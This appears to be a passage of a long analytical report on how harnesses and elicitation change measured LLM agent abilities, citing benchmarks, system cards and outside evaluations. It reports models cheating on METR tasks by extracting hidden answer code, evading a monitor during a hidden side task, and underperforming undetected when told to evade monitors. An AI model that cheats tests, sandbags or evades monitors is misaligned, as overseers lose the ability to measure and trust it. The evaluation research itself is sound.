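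LawBench had only 100 test cases, so a 4-point deficit could easily be chance. But when Kim and colleagues repeated the optimisation three times, the small model's average over the classification tests at 64 attempts was below the large model's each time. Optimising a harness for the 120B model gave a similar result. Its LawBench score rose from 28% to 39% at one attempt but fell from 60% to 59% at 64 attempts.

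The classification tests may understate the coverage of the optimised harness. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, so attempts differed mainly because the harness supplied different material. The original harness drew new solved examples for each attempt, while the optimised one selected the most relevant information, which probably made its inputs more similar across attempts. Adding some randomness might have produced a few more correct answers.

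### Hard questions

The other two tests required the model to act. In HotpotQA it had to search for the facts it needed, and in AppWorld it had to write code to operate simulated everyday apps. On both, the optimised harnesses came close to the stronger alternative overall. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B also beat Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, on a single attempt. The researchers accepted correct answers inside full sentences, so better formatting doesn't explain this. Under the usual exact-match rule, the 32B model had looked worse than the 8B model even in the same harness.

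On the hard tasks, the optimised harnesses never beat the stronger alternative at any number of attempts:

| Hard tasks, coverage after 128 attempts | Original harness (%) | Optimised harnesses (%) | Stronger alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7 | 70.7–73.2 | 78.0 |
| AppWorld | 82.5 | 88.9–92.1 | 92.1 |

The HotpotQA percentages correspond to 29, 30 and 32 questions out of 41, so the better harness added at most one question and the larger model's advantage was two or three. The AppWorld gain is more convincing, at four to six extra tasks out of 63. The stronger alternative there was the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with high instead of medium reasoning effort, so the best harness increased coverage about as much as more reasoning did.

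Kim and colleagues tried to raise coverage on hard HotpotQA questions by optimising a new harness on a set with more hard questions. Single-attempt success rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, nearly level with the 32B model, but coverage didn't change. All 40 candidate harnesses from one earlier optimisation also stayed below the 32B model on the hard questions, so an unlucky choice among them can't explain the shortfall.

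### A search query that made a fact reachable

One HotpotQA question shows how a harness can make a new task possible for a model. To answer it, the model needed a short article about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. Both harnesses allowed two searches. In the original harness, the second search query restated the question. The search tool ranks articles by matching words, and the Litto article didn't come up in any of 128 attempts. The model reported that its sources did not mention the film's producer.

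The optimised harness had the model run a second search for the name it had identified from the first. The model found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Running the original harness more often would hardly have helped, because it kept sending the search tool nearly the same words. In this case, the better harness increased coverage, not just reliability.

Qwen3-8B had the same weights in both harnesses, so it was already able to write the better query, but the original harness never got it to do so. A programmer who looked at the failed searches might have fixed the problem in a few minutes.

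The example also suggests why harnesses add more when a task involves gathering information. In a classification task, the harness can select examples and rearrange the input, but the input already contains all the facts of the case. In a search task, each action determines what the model reads next, so a harness that improves the first few actions can supply facts the model would otherwise never see. On HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-20B reached 89.0% coverage with an optimised harness, compared with 85.3% for the 120B model with the original harness.

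*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The second search depends on the result of the first, so a model that may search only once can't make up for it with more attempts, except by guessing. The paper therefore measures coverage against both the number of attempts and the number of actions allowed in each. Its experiment tested training, not harnesses. Out of 100 questions of this type, training a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool brought five new ones within reach and lost one, while on mathematics without tools it gained three problems and lost three. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the same explanation.

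A harness can also help a model finish its work without improving the work. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) automatically improved a harness for travel-planning tasks. With Qwen3.5-4B, the share of new tasks on which the model delivered a plan rose from 55% to 90%, and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.30. But on tasks where it delivered a plan both with and without the full harness, the average quality barely changed. The larger Qwen3.5-9B already delivered a plan nearly every time, and its plans did get better. About a quarter of its runs still ended in a poor plan, until further training cut this to about one in twenty.

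### Gains that don't carry over

Higher coverage on one benchmark may not extend to other tasks. Kim and colleagues tested their optimised classification harness on three new datasets, and its coverage was 6 to 11 points lower than the original harness's. The optimised harness chose its prompt based on the number of possible labels and their length. On a set of questions from bank customers, this rule selected a prompt that allowed several labels, as LawBench requires, although each question had only one correct label.

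In extreme cases the harness replaces the model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* describes a harness built for a 0.8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The optimiser expanded it from 66 lines to a 503-line program with a table of where objects are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. This program solved every task used in the optimisation without calling the model. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and optimiser with significant gains, such shortcuts accounted for 54% of the improvement on average, and extra computing for another 14%.

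### Harnesses that models build for themselves

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether a model's improvements to its harness carry over to unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Each model received documentation of the games' interface and a coding agent, but no advice on how to design a harness. It wrote a harness, used it to play five practice games, and revised the code after studying the records. It then repeated the play and revision once, which produced a third version. The researchers ran all three versions on the practice games and on 20 other public games whose results the model never saw. They tested nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, with three separate runs each, for a total of 81 harnesses and 2,025 evaluations.

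The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the practice games but only 2.8 points on the held-out games, from 24.5 to 27.3. Held-out scores rose in 15 runs and fell in 12. The 95% interval for the held-out gain was −1.4 to 7.4 points, which is consistent with either no benefit or a moderate one. The study was large enough to reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more.

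| Model (reasoning setting) | First harness, held-out score | After two revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 82.9 | 94.4 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (extra high) | 31.3 | 40.0 | +8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 11.7 | 15.4 | +3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (high) | 21.1 | 23.8 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 26.2 | 28.6 | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 42.0 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
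| GPT-5.6 Luna (high) | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (high) | 4.2 | 0.7 | −3.5 |

Astra gained the most, and without it the average gain would be 1.7 points. With three runs per row, the differences between models could be luck. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times, and its scores ranged from 43 to 55. But some large changes were real. When they repeated the evaluation for a run that had gained 33 points and one that had lost 15, they found changes of about the same size.

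The 2.8-point gain reflects how well models improve their own harnesses in two rounds, not how much a better harness could add. Tycho, a human-developed harness, reaches 100 on the same 20 games with Opus 5 at extra high reasoning, whereas the model's own revised harnesses averaged 40. But Tycho's developers used all the public games to choose its design, and it calls the model hundreds of times per game, compared with about 18 for the harnesses Opus 5 wrote. The models also changed the code in all 54 revisions, even when they already had a good harness. Keeping whichever version did best on the practice games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.5 points, though Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results.

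They also swapped harnesses between models, which shows more directly how much a harness can help a weak model. Terra and Luna scored only 1 to 6 points higher with harnesses written by the stronger Sol than with their own, and 19 to 26 points lower than Sol did with the same harnesses. A good harness could not make up for their weaker play. Sonnet's harnesses were themselves the problem, since even Sol scored close to zero with them.

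### What remains open for stronger models

Neither study shows whether a better harness increases the coverage of the strongest models. Kim and colleagues measured coverage, but only for open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters. Lehmann and Vahdati tested much stronger models but ran nearly all their harnesses only once per game. The share of held-out games that models completed rose from 13.5% to 17.4%, but one attempt per game isn't enough to tell whether the models would sometimes have completed the extra games before.

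Other studies of strong models report different results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, optimised harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. On 34 tasks kept out of the optimisation, the average score was 63.2% both before and after. When they used all the tasks for both optimisation and testing, making five attempts and using the benchmark's tests to pick one worked better than revising the harness. *Harness-Delta Attribution* also reports no gain for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified. The model's score on a mathematics test rose by 49 points, but the whole rise came from shortcuts specific to that benchmark.

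Strong models can still gain a lot in average success rate. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that a harness optimised only for a weaker Qwen model also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.4% to 93.6%. The Qwen model gained far more, from 29.2% to 78.0%, though Gemini had much less room to improve. Because these are averages, the gains may reflect better reliability alone.

The best sign of higher coverage comes from harnesses that change during a task. Wang and colleagues let models write new tools and notes while playing each ARC-AGI-3 game, with the same 2,000-action limit as a fixed harness. Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Terra scored 100 on one game where it had scored no higher than 12 with any of the three other setups. A jump that large is unlikely to be luck, but smaller rises on single games could be, since scores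 on the same game often vary by 20 points or more between runs with the same harness.

These games, like the *Blow Out* question, depend heavily on gathering information, so strong models may also gain coverage mainly on tasks where they have to explore. Testing this would require running the same frozen model dozens of times per task in both an ordinary harness and the best one available. Such tests are expensive. Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that running each of their harnesses ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to their $18,000 study.

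## How fully developers draw out a model's abilities before release

A developer has its model before anyone else does and can afford more testing than most outside researchers. If it searches well, later harnesses should bring few surprises. When a model's public score does jump after release, there are three possible explanations:

- The developer already knew about the ability, but outsiders tested the model in a harness that hid it.
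- The developer could have found the ability with existing methods but didn't look for it.
- The ability needed a method that nobody had invented yet, as with GPT-3 before step-by-step prompting.

A developer that knew about an ability can allow for it in its risk assessment, even if the model's public score is low. A developer that didn't look for it will have understated the risk, an error that more effort would have prevented. If the method needed to draw out the ability doesn't exist yet, more effort with known methods won't help, and the developer can only leave a safety margin for gains it can't foresee.

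### Harness work before release

Developers now do much of the harness work themselves. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, the same context features it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Because the training harness is much like the one users will have, outsiders have less to gain by building better harnesses after release.

Developers also measure how much tools add to a model's performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is publicly available, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users. On several tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with and without tools such as code execution, image cropping or web search.

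| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD (writing code that reproduces a 3D part; maximum 1) | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| GDP.pdf (questions about professional documents) | 85.4% | 85.1% |

Tools roughly doubled the model's scores on the two visual tests. If Anthropic had tested the model only without tools, an outsider could have found this gain after release and reported a large scaffolding overhang. Extra spending doesn't fully explain the gain, since Anthropic finds that analysing images with code can be much cheaper than reasoning for longer.

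Anthropic also tested teams of agents. On ProgramBench, a team of five took half as long as a single agent to pass an average of 60% of the hidden tests. A lead agent that could create its own helpers had the highest final score. Both arrangements used more tokens than a single agent to reach a given score, so part of the benefit came from the extra tokens.

Safety thresholds for dangerous abilities can refer to a model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra meets this threshold "with the right tools and access", so a test in a poor harness could not have settled whether the model met it.

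### Getting past refusals

A model may be able to help with a weapon even if it refuses to. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for much of its testing for biological and chemical weapons capabilities, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

This version is an imperfect substitute for the final model. It still refused or did poorly on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that it had worse scientific judgement than the final model, which would make the final model look less dangerous than it is. The company considers the results relevant because the final model has similar weaknesses, but says the difference between the two versions modestly reduces its confidence.

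Results also depend on the person using the model. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4, meaning that it added nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. The company concludes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process", even for researchers with long experience of language models.

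Hacking tests are easier to automate, so a developer can try more settings. In ExploitBench, the model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and earns up to 16 points, one for each stage it reaches. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 up to 300 turns per attempt. In half of the attempts, the harness prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full attack. This instruction raised the average score from 11.80 to 12.61.

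Testers who assume that more reasoning always brings out more ability can underestimate a model. Anthropic measured how well Mythos 5.1 could carry out a hidden side task while another model monitored it, after searching for the prompts that made it most successful. Mythos 5.1 succeeded without being caught 22% of the time with reasoning switched off and 13.9% of the time with it on.

For some abilities, the main evidence comes from everyday use. Anthropic has stopped running many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models score above the best human results. Its judgement that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers rests mostly on their experience using it. This tests the model hard in one way, since the staff have strong reasons to get as much out of it as they can. But they were also trying to finish their own work, and nobody outside the company can repeat the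 assessment.

### Outside testers

Tests run through public access can understate a model's abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the classifiers blocked some test prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester could easily have attributed Opus's answers to Fable. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

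Fable 5.1's classifiers respond so consistently to hacking tests that its scores are nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic knows the underlying model is much stronger because it ran the tests on Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. Even on the more general Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, though this difference is only about two standard errors.

Selected evaluators get better access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. Even with this access, METR did not get a time horizon it considers reliable, because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and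 the higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. METR also believes a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the harness may change the measured ability in more than one way.

An outside evaluator can also check whether a developer has missed a better harness. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness and less than an hour in Codex, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both. METR thought another harness might do better, but probably not by enough to change its conclusions about risk.

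METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. Even if the assurance is true, it does not cover methods that OpenAI had not tried or that nobody had invented.

Outside evaluators also have limited time. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran three tests of its own. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. If Anthropic had used a poor harness for those benchmarks, METR would have had little chance to notice. An independent assessment of this kind therefore depends heavily on how well the developer drew out the model's abilities.

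### What developers disclose and leave out

System cards now give many of the details a reader needs to interpret a score. Anthropic usually states the harness, the reasoning setting and the number of attempts, and often a limit on tokens, turns or time. It also warns when a score depends heavily on the set-up. On OfficeQA Pro, a test using old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when it received the documents as extracted text. Databricks, which created the test, got 57.9% from Fable 5 when the model had to read them as images.

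Most of the missing information is about the search for better prompts and harnesses. For its four tests of hacking ability, Anthropic doesn't say how many it tried, or how much the score rose as its staff worked on them. Further gains would be more likely if the score was still rising when they stopped than if it had levelled off after weeks of work. On ExploitBench, Anthropic used the uniform harness supplied by the benchmark's creators, which makes models easier to compare but doesn't show what Mythos could achieve with a harness built for it.

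Some of the evidence is not public. The public version of Anthropic's risk report omits many of the company's measures of how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on one source it could not disclose. METR evaluated both OpenAI models under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its reports before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

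Developers also leave some versions untested. GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5 with extra computing power for parallel reasoning. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on GPT-5 Pro because it considered the ordinary version's results a strong guide. The later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro either. Any gain from the extra computing power would fall outside the strict definition of a scaffolding overhang, but OpenAI could still have measured it.

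A developer can revise a system card after release. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after release because it had configured the original test wrongly. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that combine Astra with existing agent features. A release-day assessment may therefore not cover the harnesses in which the developer itself will soon sell the model.

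### The argument over a hidden overhang

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argued in 2025 that developers don't search nearly enough for what their models can do. In Alfour's view, they must choose between studying the models they have and building the next ones, and competition pushes them towards building. Far more research goes into improving the newest models than into finding out what GPT-3 or Llama 2 could do. A company that got everything it could out of one model before starting the next would leave a much smaller overhang.

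Alfour concludes that many safety plans wrongly assume tests will reveal a model's full abilities. A developer may promise to stop or add protections when a model reaches a certain ability level. If tests miss part of that ability, the model may be well past the limit by the time anyone notices. Alfour thinks people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist. Research on the problem is also awkward for anyone worried about AI, because a technique that reveals more ability in an old model will probably make new models more capable too.

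The most detailed reply was that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks many times and strengthens whatever earns a high score. This should draw out most of the easily reached ability, at least on tasks like those in training and with a similar token budget. The reply made two exceptions:

- Messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check, may still be under-elicited. But a cautious evaluator can assume that a model could do as well on them as it does on the tasks it trained on, and ask whether that level would be dangerous.
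- Spending very large sums on running a model, comparable to human wages or higher, might produce results that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later. The high cost would make this impractical for most purposes.

Alfour answered that the overhang had grown in some ways and shrunk in others, and stressed that people consistently underestimate it. Even an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brought large gains. Safety tests will overestimate safety unless today's evaluators are better at drawing out a model's abilities than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

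Another participant asked for a concrete task that current models failed but could do with a better harness. Alfour listed general methods, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and sampling, and said that being unable to think of examples now proves little, because people know much more about using models than they did three years ago. This is a reasonable warning about unknown methods, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the overhang. Someone else suggested a better test, which is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago, given the best available elicitation, could match today's models.

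### What the evidence supports on each side

The evidence for the reply is strongest in coding. Developers train models heavily on coding tasks, and controlled comparisons of good coding harnesses mostly find small differences. The older-model test also supports the reply. GPT-4o's best result on SWE-bench Verified was about 39% in the open harnesses, while later models score above 70% even in a minimal one.

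Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also offers a plausible mechanism, arguing that training after the initial run mostly extracts behaviour already latent in the model. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can achieve more than training on millions of worked examples. But the same argument implies that the model had a great deal of latent ability before this training. One participant in the debate thought that harnesses had little left to add on coding, yet took the arrival of reasoning models as evidence of an overhang that further training could close. Someone who can only change the harness may not be able to draw out that ability.

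GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 scores support Alfour less than they first seem to, because much of the explanation is that the outside tester's harness lacked retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI already used. OpenAI says it had seen this happen before, when someone else ran a public benchmark in a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. Low public scores of this kind mislead forecasters more than they mislead the developer.

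Schema, an outside harness, raised the score much further than those two settings did, using existing techniques and some second attempts. OpenAI may have tried something similar privately, but its July report included no score higher than the settings produced. The extra gain looks more like an ability that the developer could have found but did not look for. The older-model test also has a different result here, because a model from June came close to the score that its successor reached in September, although on different games.

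For messy tasks, the best-known evidence is Project Vend, in which Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop. The model did not do particularly well. Anthropic attributed many of its mistakes to the harness, which needed more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools, and said such improvements had brought rapid progress in other areas. It therefore still considered AI middle managers plausible.

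Both sides can accept this, since Alfour would expect hidden ability and the reply had named messy work as the likely exception. One participant in the debate added that far fewer hours had probably gone into harnesses for running shops than into Claude Code, which earns Anthropic money. Another objected that models may simply be worse at such work. Anthropic's explanation is only a diagnosis of what went wrong, so it can't settle the disagreement. A proper test would give the same model better tools and let it run the shop again.

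The proposal to use performance on trained tasks as an upper limit has some support from METR, which treats its coding results in much the same way because agents usually do worse in real life than on benchmarks. It notes that models able to solve hard, hour-long coding tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. But the limit is only as reliable as the harness used to measure it, and it is less convincing for skills that differ greatly from coding. An evaluator can learn little from a model's success at programming about how much it could help someone in a laboratory.

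The estimate of 6 to 12 months was a guess, and another participant pointed out that the argument for it was weak. Even if GPT-5's high reasoning setting uses computing power fairly well, a much better way to use it might exist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* suggests that the benefit of using more computing power to run a model depends on the task. If the model can already solve a task this way, doing so is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But further training also lets models do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of computing power.

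On balance, the reply better describes coding and similar work with clear measures of success. Alfour's warning matters more where developers have done less training and results depend on skilled users, as in biology. The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because an overhang can shrink and still be large enough to make a safety test's result wrong.

### Abilities that known methods may not reach

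A developer can try to draw out a model's hidden abilities by fine-tuning it on examples of good work. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why this can fail. A model might do best with strategies unlike any that people use, so training it to imitate human examples would not reveal its full ability. Fine-tuning might also need more examples than the developer has.

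A model could also deliberately underperform in tests. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. This doesn't show that it does so without being instructed to. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1, but such findings become weaker evidence as models get better at hiding their abilities.

Claims that a model lacks an ability have the same problem. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this to suggest that it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls the system card's claims about this inability unjustified. The objection is reasonable, because failing to find hidden reasoning could also mean that OpenAI's methods can't detect it.

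## Open-weight models and users with few resources

People outside the AI companies can build and improve harnesses too, if they have a technique that works with their model and enough money to run it. Open-weight models matter most here, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back.

### How a technique spreads

The easiest way to get a better harness is to download one. ryanalberts's *Best of Agent Harnesses* lists 110, and the most popular are open source. For example, Strands Agents published the code behind its ARC-AGI-3 result, and anyone can run it without knowing why it works.

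Some techniques also work with other models. The rules in *Same Model, Different Harness* for shortening old tool results and interrupting stalled work raised the scores of three other models with different designs, without retuning. This makes sense, since any model with a small context window runs out of room.

Other harnesses depend on the model they were built for. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026), an engineer describes a company that randomly assigned users' tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 or the open-weight GLM-5.2. GLM answered each call more than twice as fast, but it made 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer overall. In one run it needed more rows than a database tool would show, and it kept repeating the same query. Some of the saved instructions also named tables that didn't exist. Opus had mostly worked despite these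 faults, so nobody had noticed them. The engineer recommends clearer tool descriptions and a limit on repeated calls. The company now uses GLM-5.3.

A model can do some of this adapting itself. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues had three open-weight models revise a minimal harness without help from a human engineer or a stronger model. The system kept a change only if it raised the score on at least one of two groups of tasks and lowered it on neither. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks whose records the models never read, MiniMax M2.5 improved from 40.5% to 61.9%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1%, and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%. These percentages are consistent with 42 runs per model, so the gains would be six to nine extra successes. Because the starting harness was so basic, some of the changes may only have added what a good public harness already has.

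The method still needs a set of tasks that a program can score. *Doc2Harness* (2026) adds that such gains can't be separated from those the model would have made with more search at test time. A fair test would use the same number of runs for repeated attempts in the original harness.

### An interface or the weights

A customer who uses a model through its developer's interface can change the prompts, tools, memory and control loop, and can sample many attempts. But the developer can screen requests, hide the model's reasoning or end access. binghe2727 reports in *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others* that testers lost access to Fable 5 partway through a study, before they could try its higher reasoning settings.

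Someone who has downloaded the weights can do all of this and also fine-tune the model, for example on records of its own successful runs. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their interfaces, but they decide what to allow. Fine-tuning can help once a harness stops producing gains, as in Tian and colleagues' travel-planning tests, where further training removed most of the remaining poor plans. It can also weaken a model's refusals.

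A downloaded copy of an open-weight model doesn't expire. If someone invents a better harness in two years, it will work with any copy that people have kept, whereas a company can retire a hosted model or add safeguards to it.

### Large gains from weak baselines

*Fryday #8* (Korolev, 2026), a round-up of other people's benchmarks, reports SWE-bench Pro scores for open-weight models across ten harnesses. GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2% and 52.4% depending on the harness, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model, scored between 15.2% and 36.0%. Harness rankings for different models were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so a harness that suits one model may be a poor choice for another.

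The lower scores are a very weak baseline. The score table reproduced in AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2* gives the model 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, ten points above the best of the ten harnesses. Unless the two tests differed in some important way, the outsiders failed to match a score GLM-5.2 already had and found no hidden ability. Kimchi, which makes a coding agent, also fell short of the table on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It ran GLM-5.2 in four products and found a 13-point spread, with its own product first at 72.6%, while the table gives 81.0% in a plain harness.

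Sometimes a single missing tool explains most of the gap between a model's published score and the score a user gets. msukhareva describes a developer who tried to reproduce the 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro listed in Qwen3.6-27B's model card. The model scored about 28% with only a command line and 50.7% after a tool for replacing text in a file was added.

Korolev also quotes a rise from 19.1% to 73.4% for GLM 5.1 on Claw-SWE-Bench, a set of 350 real software issues in eight groups of programming languages. The revised version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives 19.3% and 71.2%, averaged over three runs. Both scores come from OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose harness, but with different adapters connecting it to the benchmark. With the bare adapter, the model had to write out its patch as text, and one wrong line number can make such a patch unusable. The grader could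 not apply 69.1% of these patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the software produced the patch.

Most of the 52-point gain came from fixing a format. The grader could apply the model's patches on 30.9% of the tasks, and the model solved 19.3%, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct. That is not far below the 71.2% of tasks solved with the full adapter, though the tasks with usable patches may have been easier than average.

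Zheng and colleagues then compared seven harnesses that all had full adapters, running each three times with three models:

| Harness | GLM 5.1 (%) | Qwen 3.6-flash (%) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| GenericAgent, revised by Meta-Harness | 65.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
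| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 |

The largest gap is 24 points, for Qwen, but it falls to 10 without the two versions of GenericAgent. Without them, the gaps are 4 points for GLM and 6 for DeepSeek.

The table also allows a rough comparison between improving a harness automatically and downloading a different one. Meta-Harness, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposing the changes, raised GenericAgent's scores by only 3 to 7 points, even though it revised the harness on the same tasks that Zheng and colleagues used for the final test. Switching from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent, which is open source, raised scores by 10 to 24 points.

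### Small models on a home computer

The largest gains relative to the baseline come from models small enough to run on a laptop. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models with one to nine billion parameters. The harness keeps its instructions short and blocks repeated actions. When the model reports that it has finished, the harness checks the files in the working directory and keeps the run going if something is missing.

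They compared it with three open-source harnesses on 18 tasks, such as cleaning a data set, fixing a bug or writing a manual. A program scored the resulting files from 0 to 1.

| Harness | 2B model | 4B model | 12B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| OpenCode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |

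In Mingbird, the 2B model outscored every larger model run in another harness, except the 35B model in OpenCode. One of the scores it beat, the 35B model's 0.092 in agent-mini, was due to a technical failure in connecting the two. Wang and Huang got a similar result with a second 2B model, which scored 0.779 in Mingbird and at most 0.239 elsewhere. But they wrote the harness, the tasks and the scoring program, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The tasks are also fairly easy, since the four models' scores in Mingbird are within 0.12 of each other, so the result doesn't mean that a 2B model can do the work of a much larger one on hard problems.

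In the other harnesses, the 2B model stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least 90 minutes for each task, and 31 runs scored zero. On 18 new tasks, the average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710 when Wang and Huang turned off the completion checks and a reminder about the to-do list. Telling the model in the prompt to check its files before finishing did not close the gap between Mingbird and the other harnesses, so the gain seems to depend on software that enforces the check.

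Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, extended the comparison to five harnesses and four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, all on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Mingbird had the highest average at every size. They had planned four comparisons between Mingbird and goose in advance, and only those for the smallest and largest models were statistically significant after correction.

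This time, the completion checks made no clear difference at any size. A rule against repeated actions was important for the smallest model. Removing that rule lowered the 0.75B model's score by 0.411 and left 8 of the 18 tasks with no output. The two studies may disagree about the checks because they used different small models and different versions of Mingbird.

Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 exited without an error. A tester who counted an error-free exit as success would have wrongly passed all 85.

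### Why a model may be too weak for a harness

OpenCode was nearly useless with both 2B models but almost as good as Mingbird with the 35B one. A harness requires the model to do certain things unaided, and a model that can't do them gets no benefit from the rest of the harness.

Formatting tool calls correctly is the most basic of these skills. Suppose a task takes 30 calls and a single malformed call ends the run. A model that formats 99.9% of its calls correctly completes 97% of its runs, but a model that formats 90% correctly completes only 4%. If the harness returns an error message and allows one retry per call, and the retry has the same chance of success, the weaker model gets 99% of its calls right and completes 74% of its runs. The retry raises the completion rate by 70 percentage points for the weaker model and 3 for the stronger one.

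The harness's own text also takes up space in the model's context window. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone would fill half of the 32,000-token window used in Wang and Huang's tests. In the version of Mingbird used for the 18-task comparison, they took up 774 tokens.

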